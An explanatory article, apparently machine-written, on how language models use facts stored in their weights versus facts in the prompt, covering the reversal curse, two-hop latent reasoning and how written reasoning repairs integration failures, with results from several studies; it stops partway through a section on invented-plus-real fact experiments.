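# In-weights and in-context reasoning in language models, and why written reasoning repairs failures to combine stored facts

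## What is the difference between knowing a fact in the weights and having it in the context?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it can draw on a fact in two ways. It may have learned the fact in training, which adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, or the fact may be in the text it is working on. Researchers call the first in-weights (or parametric) knowledge and the second in-context knowledge. A model that learned two facts in training often fails to combine them when it has to answer immediately, and often cannot reverse one of them, such as by producing "B is A" after learning "A is B". It does much better when the same sentences are in its prompt. It can also usually combine facts it learned in training if it is allowed to write out the steps.

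### How a model produces text

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a language model as a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer revises those lists, partly by mixing in information from other tokens, which is called attention. In a sentence about a student and an easy class, for example, attention can make the numbers for "it" reflect that "it" means the class. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token that might come next.

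A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. To write a sentence, the program repeatedly adds the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

The weights, also called parameters, are set beforehand by training and stay fixed while this goes on. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as example conversations. Experimenters also use fine-tuning to insert a new fact, by writing the fact in many wordings and training the model on them.

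A model uses the same number of layers for hard questions as for easy ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps in one pass through a network of L layers, because each layer works only on the output of the layer below. A longer prompt gives the network more material to process in parallel but no extra steps. The model gets extra steps only by producing a token and feeding it back in. A model that writes T tokens runs T passes in sequence, and the tokens carry information from each pass to the next.

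### Two places for one fact

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses two invented facts, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the made-up city of Showing. If fine-tuning puts the first fact in the weights, it does so by slightly changing a great many numbers rather than by storing a sentence about Russ. The evidence that the weights hold the fact is that the model answers "Hay" when asked whom Russ married. If the experimenter puts the sentence in the prompt instead, the weights don't change. The model can attend to the sentence's tokens while it processes that prompt, but they are no longer available in a later prompt that omits them.

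*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) also gives different storage limits for weights and context. If a fine-tune can change P parameters and each takes b bits, the changed weights can hold at most b × P bits of information about the new data. That limit is fixed before the data arrive, and when the fine-tune covers all of the model's parameters, the new data share the space with whatever pretraining left there. A context loses nothing as long as the text fits in the model's window (the length it can process at once), and loses whatever falls outside. These limits apply only to storage, and a model may store a fact and still be unable to use it.

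Models also use information differently depending on whether it is in the weights or the context. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), transformers (the standard architecture for language models) trained on artificial stimuli tended to apply a compact rule to new cases when the information was in their weights. When it was in the context, they mostly compared new cases with the examples given there. But models pretrained on ordinary language also relied on rules when the information was in the context, and larger models did so more. The difference therefore depends on what the model was trained on as well as its architecture.

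Most of the later evidence concerns two ways in-weights knowledge fails. The simpler is the reversal failure, or reversal curse. A model fine-tuned on "Russ is married to Hay" answers correctly when asked about Russ, but cannot answer "Russ" when asked who is married to Hay. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on "B's mother is A" but cannot say who A's son is. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), one drawback of keeping knowledge in parameters is that it can be directional.

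The other failure occurs on questions that require both facts. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, and Hay is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question. If an experimenter demands a direct answer, meaning the city and no other text, the model has to combine the facts inside the forward pass, which is called latent reasoning. If it states each fact correctly when asked separately but cannot answer "Showing", that is an integration failure.

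Or the experimenter can allow written reasoning (also called chain of thought), in which the model writes intermediate steps first, for example "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." The early passes only have to get from Russ to Hay, which takes one stored fact. Writing "Hay" copies that fact from the weights into the context. The later passes start from a text that contains "Hay", so they only have to get from Hay to Showing, which again takes one stored fact.

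Writing stored facts into the context can help a model even when the question needs only one fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason in writing about mostly single-fact questions and extracted the facts it wrote. They removed statements that gave the answer away, put the remaining facts into the prompt and switched reasoning off. This short list recovered most of the improvement that reasoning had brought. The mechanism is risky because the model may write down invented facts, and reasoning that contained them was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

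Text can also enter the context from outside the model. In retrieval, a system fetches stored text, for instance from a database or a search engine, and places it in the prompt. What a model learned in training may be incomplete or out of date, and Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that correcting it by retraining is expensive. Retrieved text doesn't guarantee a right answer, because models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned.

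### Four conditions

We can vary where the facts are and whether the model may write before it answers. Combining these choices gives four conditions, shown here for the question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

| | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts in the weights** | Training supplied both facts and the prompt holds only the question. Tests whether the model can recall and combine them within a forward pass. | Same training and same question, but the model may write "Hay" first. Tests whether it can recall the facts one at a time and combine them on the page. |
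| **Facts in the context** | The prompt states both facts. Tests whether a forward pass can combine them when the model has no need to recall them. | The prompt states both facts and the model may write steps. Tests whether it can handle the question at all, with every other obstacle out of the way. |

Going down the left-hand column changes only where the facts are, and going along the top row changes only whether the model may write. The usual vocabulary does not separate these two changes. Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls reasoning "out-of-context" when it is needed to reach a conclusion but its steps do not appear in the text. The primer's example is a question about who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born, which a model can answer immediately or after first writing "1989". By that definition, the whole left-hand column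 could count as out-of-context reasoning, including the cell where the prompt states the facts. Evans's slide deck, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, instead compares premises in the prompt, with written steps allowed, to premises scattered over separate training documents, with no written steps. Those are opposite corners of the table, so the comparison cannot show whether a difference in accuracy comes from the place of the facts or from the writing.

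Experiments that hold one factor constant are more informative. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents and, in the other arm, put the documents in the prompt. For their largest datasets, they kept only one document in eight in the prompt, partly because long contexts caused interference, so the two arms don't match exactly there. They scored the model by the likelihood it gave each candidate answer. The model wrote no steps in either arm, so the comparison stays within the left-hand column. For two-hop questions, Balesni and colleagues covered three of the four cells, omitting the one where the model has the facts in its prompt and may also write steps.

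A low score in the top left-hand cell may only mean that the model never learned the facts. Experimenters therefore also ask the one-hop questions, whom Russ married and where Hay was born. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained answered these correctly. A wrong answer to a one-hop question would not prove that the weights lack the fact, because *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

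### Why experimenters invent their facts

Russ and Hay are more useful than a real married couple because a right answer about a real couple is weak evidence that the model combined two facts. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that answers "Yoko Ono" may have identified John Lennon as the performer and then recalled his wife. It may also have memorised the whole question and answer from its training text, or linked "Imagine" directly to "Yoko Ono" because the two names so often appear together. Searching the training text can't easily rule out these last two explanations, since filtering documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus is notoriously hard. Even for the Taylor Swift question, Evans claims only that the answer is probably not memorised.

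Using invented people lets the experimenter know exactly what the model has seen about them. Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and a birth city, and wrote each question and answer in 30 wordings so that the model would learn the fact and not just a sentence. The training data included worked two-hop questions for 450 of the triplets, so that the model could learn the skill. It contained only the separate facts for the other 243, and the two-hop questions about these formed the test. No training document connects Russ with Showing, so a model that reliably links them must have combined the two facts about Hay.

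Lampinen and colleagues went further and invented the words. For one dataset, they took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense, so that a sentence such as "dogs are mammals" becomes "gruds are abmes". Each wrong answer is true of some other category in the dataset, which stops the model from guessing based on which words tend to go together. On the simpler datasets, they also tested the model before any fine-tuning, and it scored near chance, as expected if pretraining didn't help it answer.

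A model learns invented facts in a brief fine-tune, whereas it learned facts about Lennon throughout pretraining, so the two kinds may not work alike. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, returned to real facts and reports that models are much less successful at composing synthetic ones. To limit lucky guesses, Greenblatt built questions from unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals someone's age at death, and chose them so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5 per cent. Greenblatt excluded phrases such as "17th US president" because a model can turn that into "Andrew Johnson" almost as if it were another spelling of his name, which leaves only one real hop. Gemini 3 Pro still correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions without written reasoning, against 9.7 per cent for the much older GPT-4.

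Success at combining two invented facts in a single pass is therefore stronger evidence for latent reasoning than failure is against it. If a model succeeds, latent reasoning is almost the only explanation left. A failure may result from how fine-tuning stores facts, and the same model might do better with facts from pretraining.

### Two questions

Suppose a model can say that Russ married Hay but answers wrongly when asked who Hay married. Does it know that the two are married? A database would return the same record for either question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) argue that models work differently. They found that models used distinct sets of parameters when applying the same fact to different tasks, and that facts learned on one task often did not appear on others. This resembles what philosophers call fragmentation, the view that an agent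 holds its information in parts, each available for some tasks and not for others. So the first question is what the contrast between weights and context shows about how models hold knowledge.

The second question is whether the knowledge belongs to the model or to the whole system. Many models now run inside what developers call agents, which Millière and Buckner describe as modular systems that join a language model to external tools and databases. Such a system can write down that Russ's spouse is Hay, look up Hay's birthplace, which the weights lack, and answer "Showing", even though no single forward pass performed all of these steps. One may count the model, the page and the database together as one agent that knows where Russ's spouse was born, or count the model alone as the agent and treat the page and the database as its notes.

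## Does the reversal failure disappear when the fact is in the prompt?

For most models tested, the reversal failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the failure and found that it almost vanished in this setting. The comparison was uneven, because the model had to learn 90 facts in training but read only one at a time in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues later used the same documents for training and in the prompt. Their model still reversed facts better from the prompt, though how much better depended on the kind of fact.

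### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues invented 90 celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of them, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, the description came first. The training data described the remaining 30 in both orders, as a hint that such sentences work both ways. With 30 paraphrases of each sentence, the training set had 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on it.

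When a question followed the training order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name from a description 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description from a name 50 per cent of the time (an exact match is harder for a description). When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1 per cent or less.

A model could answer wrongly and still have learned something, so the researchers also checked whether the right name had become more probable than a random name from the training data. They did three training runs at each model size, and none showed a significant difference. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. A larger training set, other training settings and a different model, Llama-1, didn't help either.

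They then tested real facts, without any fine-tuning. When they asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. (A chart caption in the same paper gives 28 per cent.) For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

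This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. Berglund and colleagues did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, and could only suppose that it rarely mentioned the parent first. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without that kind of training showed the same gap. The two questions are also not exact inverses. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that, in general, swapping A and B only tests reversal if the new question is a valid inverse of the relation in the training text. A parent may have several children, so naming the celebrity's sister is correct but counts as a miss. Berglund and colleagues gave the model ten attempts to allow for this.

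Berglund and colleagues also tested reversal in context, using the same invented celebrities and GPT-3 models that had never seen them. Each prompt gave three worked examples, then stated a fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Every model scored 100 per cent in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.67 per cent in one of them. The same model had scored close to zero on reversals after fine-tuning.

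However, that prompt made the task very easy, because it contained only one statement about the person and the model could succeed by copying the name from it. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) used prompts where such copying can fail. After "The son of Michael is John", the model had to continue "The father of John is". A model that copies the name at the end of the first sentence answers "John" instead of "Michael". Across 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Mistral 7B, a larger and later model, largely avoided this error. So putting a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can reverse it.

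### The same documents in training and in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using the same documents to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and to fill its prompt. They compared the likelihoods the model assigned to candidate answers, but did not show it the list of candidates. If they had, the model could have started from the right name and recalled the fact in its original direction.

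The first dataset was the set of invented celebrities. Its training sentences always put a celebrity's name before the description. The test gave the model a description and asked it to choose the matching name over three other celebrities' names. With the entire dataset in its prompt, the model scored close to the maximum. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

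A score below chance means that fine-tuning had taught the model something unhelpful. Lampinen and colleagues found that the model always gave a higher likelihood to names that had come at the end of a training sentence. It had therefore learned which names tend to follow a description, and these didn't include the right answers, which had only appeared at the beginning of sentences. Some of the failure on this dataset comes from this bias, in addition to whatever the model had failed to learn about the individual celebrities.

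The next dataset had 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each comparison appeared in ten training examples with different opening phrases. A model that could reverse the comparison would give a higher likelihood to "glon are less dangerous than femp" than to "glon are more dangerous than femp". The model still did better with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but the gap was smaller than for the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that a long prompt full of nonsense words is hard for the model to use. To check, they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, and the model's accuracy from the prompt fell considerably. This suggests that the gap was smaller because the nonsense words made the prompt harder to use, though the researchers describe the test as preliminary.

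Another test used syllogisms, which require the model to combine two statements. A training example might state that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The model then had to rate six possible statements about troff and yomp, of which "All troff are yomp" is correct. Fine-tuning on 69 such examples brought the model somewhat above chance, but it did much better with the examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it may have relied on word association, since a model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may find "All X include Z" likely without doing any logic. Association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism, for instance when "some" replaces "all".

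The largest dataset was the hierarchy of animals and objects in nonsense words, which Lampinen and colleagues wrote up as 2,200 short articles. They tested the model on four things:

- **Rephrased facts**, which keep the original direction and check that the model learned the material.
- **Reversed facts**, such as going from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds".
- **Syllogisms** that combine facts from the articles.
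- **Held-out categories**, for which the articles state only the parent category, so that the model has to work out everything else that follows from it.

The model did better overall with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, and the improvement was largest for reversals and syllogisms. It also did somewhat better on rephrased facts, so part of its disadvantage after fine-tuning had nothing to do with direction. On held-out categories, the prompt barely helped. Even with the necessary facts in the prompt, the model could not reliably draw the conclusions, at least when it had to answer directly.

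On this dataset, fine-tuning alone also produced reversals at a rate above chance. Lampinen and colleagues think the rest of the hierarchy gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, the training text might contain "birds include eagles", and the test might be "eagles are a type of bird". If the text also mentions that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds through wings, without reversing the original statement. Real facts usually come with related facts, so the reversal failure may cause wrong answers less often in ordinary use than experiments on isolated invented facts suggest.

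The advantage of putting the facts in the prompt also depends on the model. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the hierarchy experiment with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the model did worse on some of the tests, including syllogisms, with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning. They did not test models from other developers.

### Adding the reversed sentences to the training data

In a further condition, Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a language model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data to improve training. They did this in two ways. In the first, they gave the model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. Their instructions included the example that "trillips are taller than zax" implies "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they put the full training set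 in the prompt and asked for everything that followed from one chosen document combined with the rest.

For the celebrities, fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked about as well as putting the documents in the prompt. It worked better than the prompt on many of the hierarchy tests, and it also helped the smaller model. The new sentences contained no outside information, since the model had inferred them all from the original documents.

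The result shows that the weights can hold a fact in both directions. Gemini failed after ordinary fine-tuning because the training text had stated the fact in only one direction. The reversal happened in a prompt, before the fine-tuning, and the model then learned the reversed sentence like any other, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to reverse stored facts.

### Which probability the training changes

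When a model trains on "Russ is married to Hay", the training procedure measures its error in predicting each token with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The loss for the last word is

−log P(Hay | "Russ is married to")

The adjustment raises the probability of "Hay" after "Russ is married to". To answer the reverse question, the model needs a different probability to be high:

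P(Russ | "Hay is married to")

In the loss for the training sentence, the term for "Russ" depends on the probability of "Russ" at the start of a text. Raising that probability does nothing in particular to raise the probability of "Russ" after "Hay is married to", which does not appear in the loss.

A model can give "Russ is married to Hay" a high probability and "Hay is married to Russ" a low one without breaking any rule of probability. Bayes' rule calculates the probability of A given B from the probability of B given A, but it applies to two descriptions of the same event, and these sentences are different texts. They are equivalent because of what marriage is, which the model would have to learn separately.

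The two probabilities depend on the same weights, so raising one could raise the other as a side effect. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but they describe the adjustment as "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on later questions that start from B. They found no sign of a side effect when they compared right names with random names.

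They also cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training documents influence a model's output. When a model predicted B from A, documents in which A came first had far more influence than documents in which B came first. This is useful support because it concerns pretraining, and Berglund and colleagues had tested only fine-tuning.

More recent results support this. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods on four reversal benchmarks and found that a model could answer reverse questions only if its training had explicitly required it to predict the entity the question asks for. Some training methods require this and so reduce the failure. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report that changing the training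 data raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversals from nearly zero to 50 per cent.

### Why a model can read a stated fact both ways

Suppose the prompt is "Russ is married to Hay. Who is married to Hay?" Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so in the statement "Russ" can't take in anything from "Hay", which comes later. But the question comes after both names, so when the model processes "Hay" in the question, it can find the earlier "Hay" and, from there, "Russ". The weights only need to contain the general skill of recognising a relation in a text and reversing it, not the marriage itself.

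Ordinary training text gives a model practice at reversing facts in its context. Berglund and colleagues note that a document often states the same fact in both orders. For example, it may introduce Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space and later refer to her as "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". The loss on the second mention includes the probability of the name given the description, but the model can predict the name by looking back at the earlier sentence. Such documents therefore teach a model to reverse what it has just read, and do much less to train it to store the fact in both directions.

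A model still has to learn the skill, as GPT-2's mistakes about fathers and sons show. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also trained small models of the same design from scratch on 12 to 50 million tokens. Up to 30 million tokens, more training made the models favour the wrong name more strongly, and at 50 million the problem eased only slightly. They suggest that extra data may at first strengthen the tendency to copy from a similar position.

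Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat reversal as one case of a wider pattern. They argue that training on a text mainly teaches a model what it needs to predict that text. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" helps a model answer "Who did Plato teach?" but does not generally enable it to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even though the sentence implies both answers. If the sentence is in the context, the model can use it to answer either question. They expect the same contrast for other tasks that a text makes possible but that training on it does not exercise, such as answering questions about it in another language.

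### One person with two representations

The direction of the loss explains why training on one sentence need not teach a model its reverse, but not why models fail to learn the general rule. Pretraining text states many couples' marriages in both orders, so a model could learn that marriage always works both ways and apply that rule to Russ and Hay. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tried to find out what prevents this.

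They trained transformers from scratch on invented entities connected by six pairs of opposite relations. For one group of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so that the models could learn the rule. For another group, it contained each fact in only one direction, and the models had to produce the other. In one version of the experiment, each entity was a single symbol with its own list of numbers inside the model, and the models did well. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

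In the other version, every entity's name had two tokens, like a first name and a surname. Accuracy on reversals was 0.0 per cent, regardless of the number of layers. In both versions, the models learned by predicting the second entity from the first, so the direction of the loss can't be the whole explanation.

Wang and Sun propose that a model represents the same named person differently in different roles. When "Hay" is the subject of a sentence, the lower layers build a representation of Hay from the name. When "Hay" is the answer, the upper layers build a representation that produces the name. Nothing makes these two representations match. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" connects Russ as a subject to Hay as an answer. The reverse question starts from Hay as a subject and needs Russ as an answer, and the training has connected neither of these to anything. Wang and Sun call this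 a binding problem, a term from cognitive science for the difficulty of joining pieces of information about one thing that are stored in different places.

They think that a second problem, entanglement, makes things worse. Two people with similar names activate some of the same units in the network, so an adjustment for one person also changes the other. Let a and b be the representations of two people, α and β the unit activations that produce them, L the loss and η the size of the training step. In a simplified layer, the representation a then changes by

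Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The ∂L/∂a term reduces the error about the first person. The ∂L/∂b term is spillover from the correction for the other person. It grows with α·β, the overlap between the two sets of activations, and is zero when they don't overlap.

To test the idea, Wang and Sun changed the network so that it predicted the internal representation of the answer instead of its name. This pushes the two representations of a person to match, and the network could then reverse many of the facts. It did worse when more entities shared a first name or surname, as expected from entanglement. Preventing the overlap alone did not help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that the mismatch is the main obstacle.

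All this comes from small networks and artificial names, and Wang and Sun had to build in knowledge of where the network represents each entity. They present the account as a conjecture, but it fits what Coda-Forno and colleagues found inside models that had learned to answer reverse questions. Those models seemed to store the two directions separately, with little sign of a single record of the fact. The account would also explain why the prompt helps. If the statement is in the prompt, the model reads both mentions of Hay and can match them without connecting a subject to an answer.

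### Reversal in newer models

The models in the main experiments are now old. Lampinen and colleagues left newer reasoning models to future work, and none of the later studies described here repeats their matched comparison on such a model. In 2026, Ma and colleagues showed that the failure still occurs under controlled training, but their model is tiny by current standards.

The best evidence on large recent models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tests 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on facts from Wikipedia. A question is "direct" if its answer comes later in the article than the entity in the question, and "reverse" if it comes earlier. The comparison uses only facts that a model could complete when it saw the original passage. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of these facts from direct questions and 74 per cent from reverse ones.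 Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. Written reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

A gap of 9 points is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different things. Wikipedia may mention Oasis before the club where they first played, while other websites mention the club first. A model trained on both doesn't have to reverse the fact. The comparison shows that direction still matters for real facts in recent models, but not how well they reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

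The researchers also asked the same questions as multiple choice. Reverse questions were then no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a model that stored the fact in only one direction could also pass the multiple-choice test. Suppose a model has only learned that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club. It may fail to produce "Oasis" when asked which band first played there. But if "Oasis" is one of the options, the name is in the prompt, and the model can use it to recall the club, in the direction it learned, and see that the answer fits.

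## Does the two-hop failure disappear when the facts are in the prompt or the steps are written out?

The two-hop failure mostly disappears when the model writes out the steps. Putting the facts in the prompt is less reliable. It was enough for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, but small models have scored close to chance even with prompts of only seven sentences. Without either kind of help, models almost always fail to combine two invented facts, but they fail much less often on some pairs of real facts.

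### How to measure the failure

A model may answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" wrongly because it doesn't know whom Russ married. That isn't an integration failure, so researchers count only the questions for which the model gets both single facts right. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 models consistently failed two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts despite answering the single questions correctly. They called this the compositionality gap. If N is the number of questions for which the model knows both facts, and C is the number of those for which it also gets the combined answer right, then

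compositionality gap = (N − C) / N

Suppose we ask a model 1,000 questions like the one about Russ. It knows the spouse in 900 cases and the spouse's birthplace in 800. If these gaps are unrelated, it knows both facts in about 720 cases, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Answering directly, it gets 216 of those 720 right and 504 wrong, so its compositionality gap is 504/720, or 70 per cent. Dividing the 504 failures by all 1,000 questions would give 50.4 per cent, but that figure would fall if the model knew fewer facts, even if it combined them no better.

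The missing facts also limit how much written reasoning can help. A model that doesn't know whom Russ married can't write "Hay" as its first step. Lucky guesses aside, this model can get at most 720 answers right, so a score of 72 per cent with written steps would mean that writing had repaired every integration failure. The limit falls as questions require more hops. A model that recalls each fact 90 per cent of the time can reach 81 per cent on two hops but only about 66 per cent on four. Gekhman and colleagues found that writing down related facts can help a model recall one it would otherwise miss, so the limit isn't completely fixed.

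*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms the gap in newer models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and on a wider range of tasks than encyclopaedic questions. The tasks included going from a park to its country and then to that country's capital, giving the opposite of a word in Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

### Two invented facts in separate documents

The experiment by Balesni and colleagues on invented couples gives the starkest result. The training data contained 68,580 question-answer pairs, including two-hop questions about 450 of the couples, answered both directly and with written steps. The test used the 243 held-out couples, for which the models had seen only the single facts.

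The researchers fine-tuned four models from 2024: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For direct answers, they told each model to write only the answer. They also restricted the Llama and Qwen models to the cities that were answers in the test, so these two could not be marked wrong for phrasing an answer oddly.

All four models scored at chance when they answered directly but did well on the same questions when they could write out the steps. Since the models had learned the single facts, almost every wrong direct answer was a failure to combine them, and the compositionality gap was close to 100 per cent. With written steps, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers suspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service caused this.

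A model can score at chance and still have learned a little, for instance if it gives the right city a slightly higher probability but still ranks another city first. Balesni and colleagues checked for this in Llama and Qwen by comparing the loss on the right city with the loss on a city from another question. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training. Berglund and colleagues had done a similar check on reversed facts and also found no sign of learning.

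Written reasoning also required some training. When the researchers removed the worked examples with written steps from the training data, Llama still answered the single questions but did much worse on two-hop questions with written steps. Training on only short answers may have weakened its habit of working through a question. A model of this size can store both facts and be allowed to write out its steps, yet still not combine the facts reliably. Llama's direct answers to two-hop questions stayed at chance with every training mixture.

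### Both facts in one training document

In the next experiment, the two facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first and the birthplace second. Llama could now answer some of the held-out questions directly.

This is weaker evidence of latent reasoning than it seems. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Showing" comes after "Russ" in a document, training can teach the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". The model can then give the right city without using the fact about Hay.

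They then put other text between the two facts. A sentence or two about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance, and facts about ten lowered it to chance. Even with ten, the model's loss was lower on the right city than on a random one, so it had learned something from the shared document.

A model could still pass the version with three other couples by association, but less easily. If it linked Russ to all four cities in the document and picked one at random, it would be right a quarter of the time, far more often than if it chose from every city in the test.

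The result matters for real facts because ordinary documents often state related facts together. For example, a biography of John Lennon would mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono.

### Both facts in the prompt

Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct without fine-tuning. They put the facts about the couple in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples, and asked for a direct answer. In their text they claim only that accuracy was "non-zero", which could be no better than chance. The prompt contained eleven birthplaces, so a model that picked one at random would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The result fits their view that models combine facts more easily when they see them together, but it can't show that the failure disappears.

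A simpler test had discouraging results. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, describes 64 models trained from scratch, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt contained the birth years of three people, followed by three more people, each described as having the same birth year as a named person in the first group. It ended with a question about the birth year of one person in the second group. The model had to find whose birth year this person shared and then find that year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent.

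Nearly all the models stayed within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 per cent. If a model follows the link in a proportion p of cases and guesses in the rest, its score is

p + (1 − p) × 1/3

which equals 50 per cent when p is a quarter. On that assumption, the best models combined the two statements only one time in four. Mixing 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt removed most of even this advantage.

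The transformers could find a single fact in the prompt. In a companion test, the prompt stated five people's birth years and asked for one of them, and they scored at least 99.5 per cent even with the 500 extra tokens. Two-hop accuracy stayed near chance when Allen-Zhu changed the wording or replaced the years with cities, colleges or full birth dates. So these models failed to combine facts even when the facts were in the prompt and didn't have to be recalled from the weights.

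They were base models, which have been pretrained but have had none of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. Most had been trained on a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Allen-Zhu argues that general text teaches two-hop reasoning very slowly, and recommends adding simple examples of it from early in pretraining. As with GPT-2's trouble with fathers and sons, a fact in the prompt helps only if the model has learned to use it.

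Large recent models can combine facts given in the prompt without writing out the steps. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop of a question. For example, one table listed physics Nobel winners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop questions without writing any steps.

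The same model, Opus 4.5, did far worse when it had to recall the facts from its weights. It got 99.7 per cent of single-fact questions from the question set right, so it could recall both facts for about 99 per cent of the two-hop questions. When it answered those two-hop questions directly, it scored below the older Opus 4, which got 31 per cent. Its compositionality gap was therefore more than two-thirds with the facts in its weights, compared with zero when the facts were in a repeated prompt.

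This is the strongest evidence that the failure disappears, but it comes from an easy version of the task, in which the model could solve each hop by finding an exact match in a table. Following the same chain through ordinary paragraphs, with varied wording and other facts in between, would be harder. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash still could not reliably draw some conclusions from articles in its prompt, but that model is much older than Opus 4.5.

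### One invented fact and one real fact

Balesni and colleagues first released their paper as *The Two-Hop Curse* and concluded that language models lack a general ability to do latent multi-hop reasoning. They changed their minds after an experiment they added in a later version.

The researchers again invented people, but connected them to real things. For example, they made up the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they trained it only on the fact about Nadia and then asked it who created her favourite language. They made 17 sets of about 20 such facts and asked 63 kinds of two-hop question about them.

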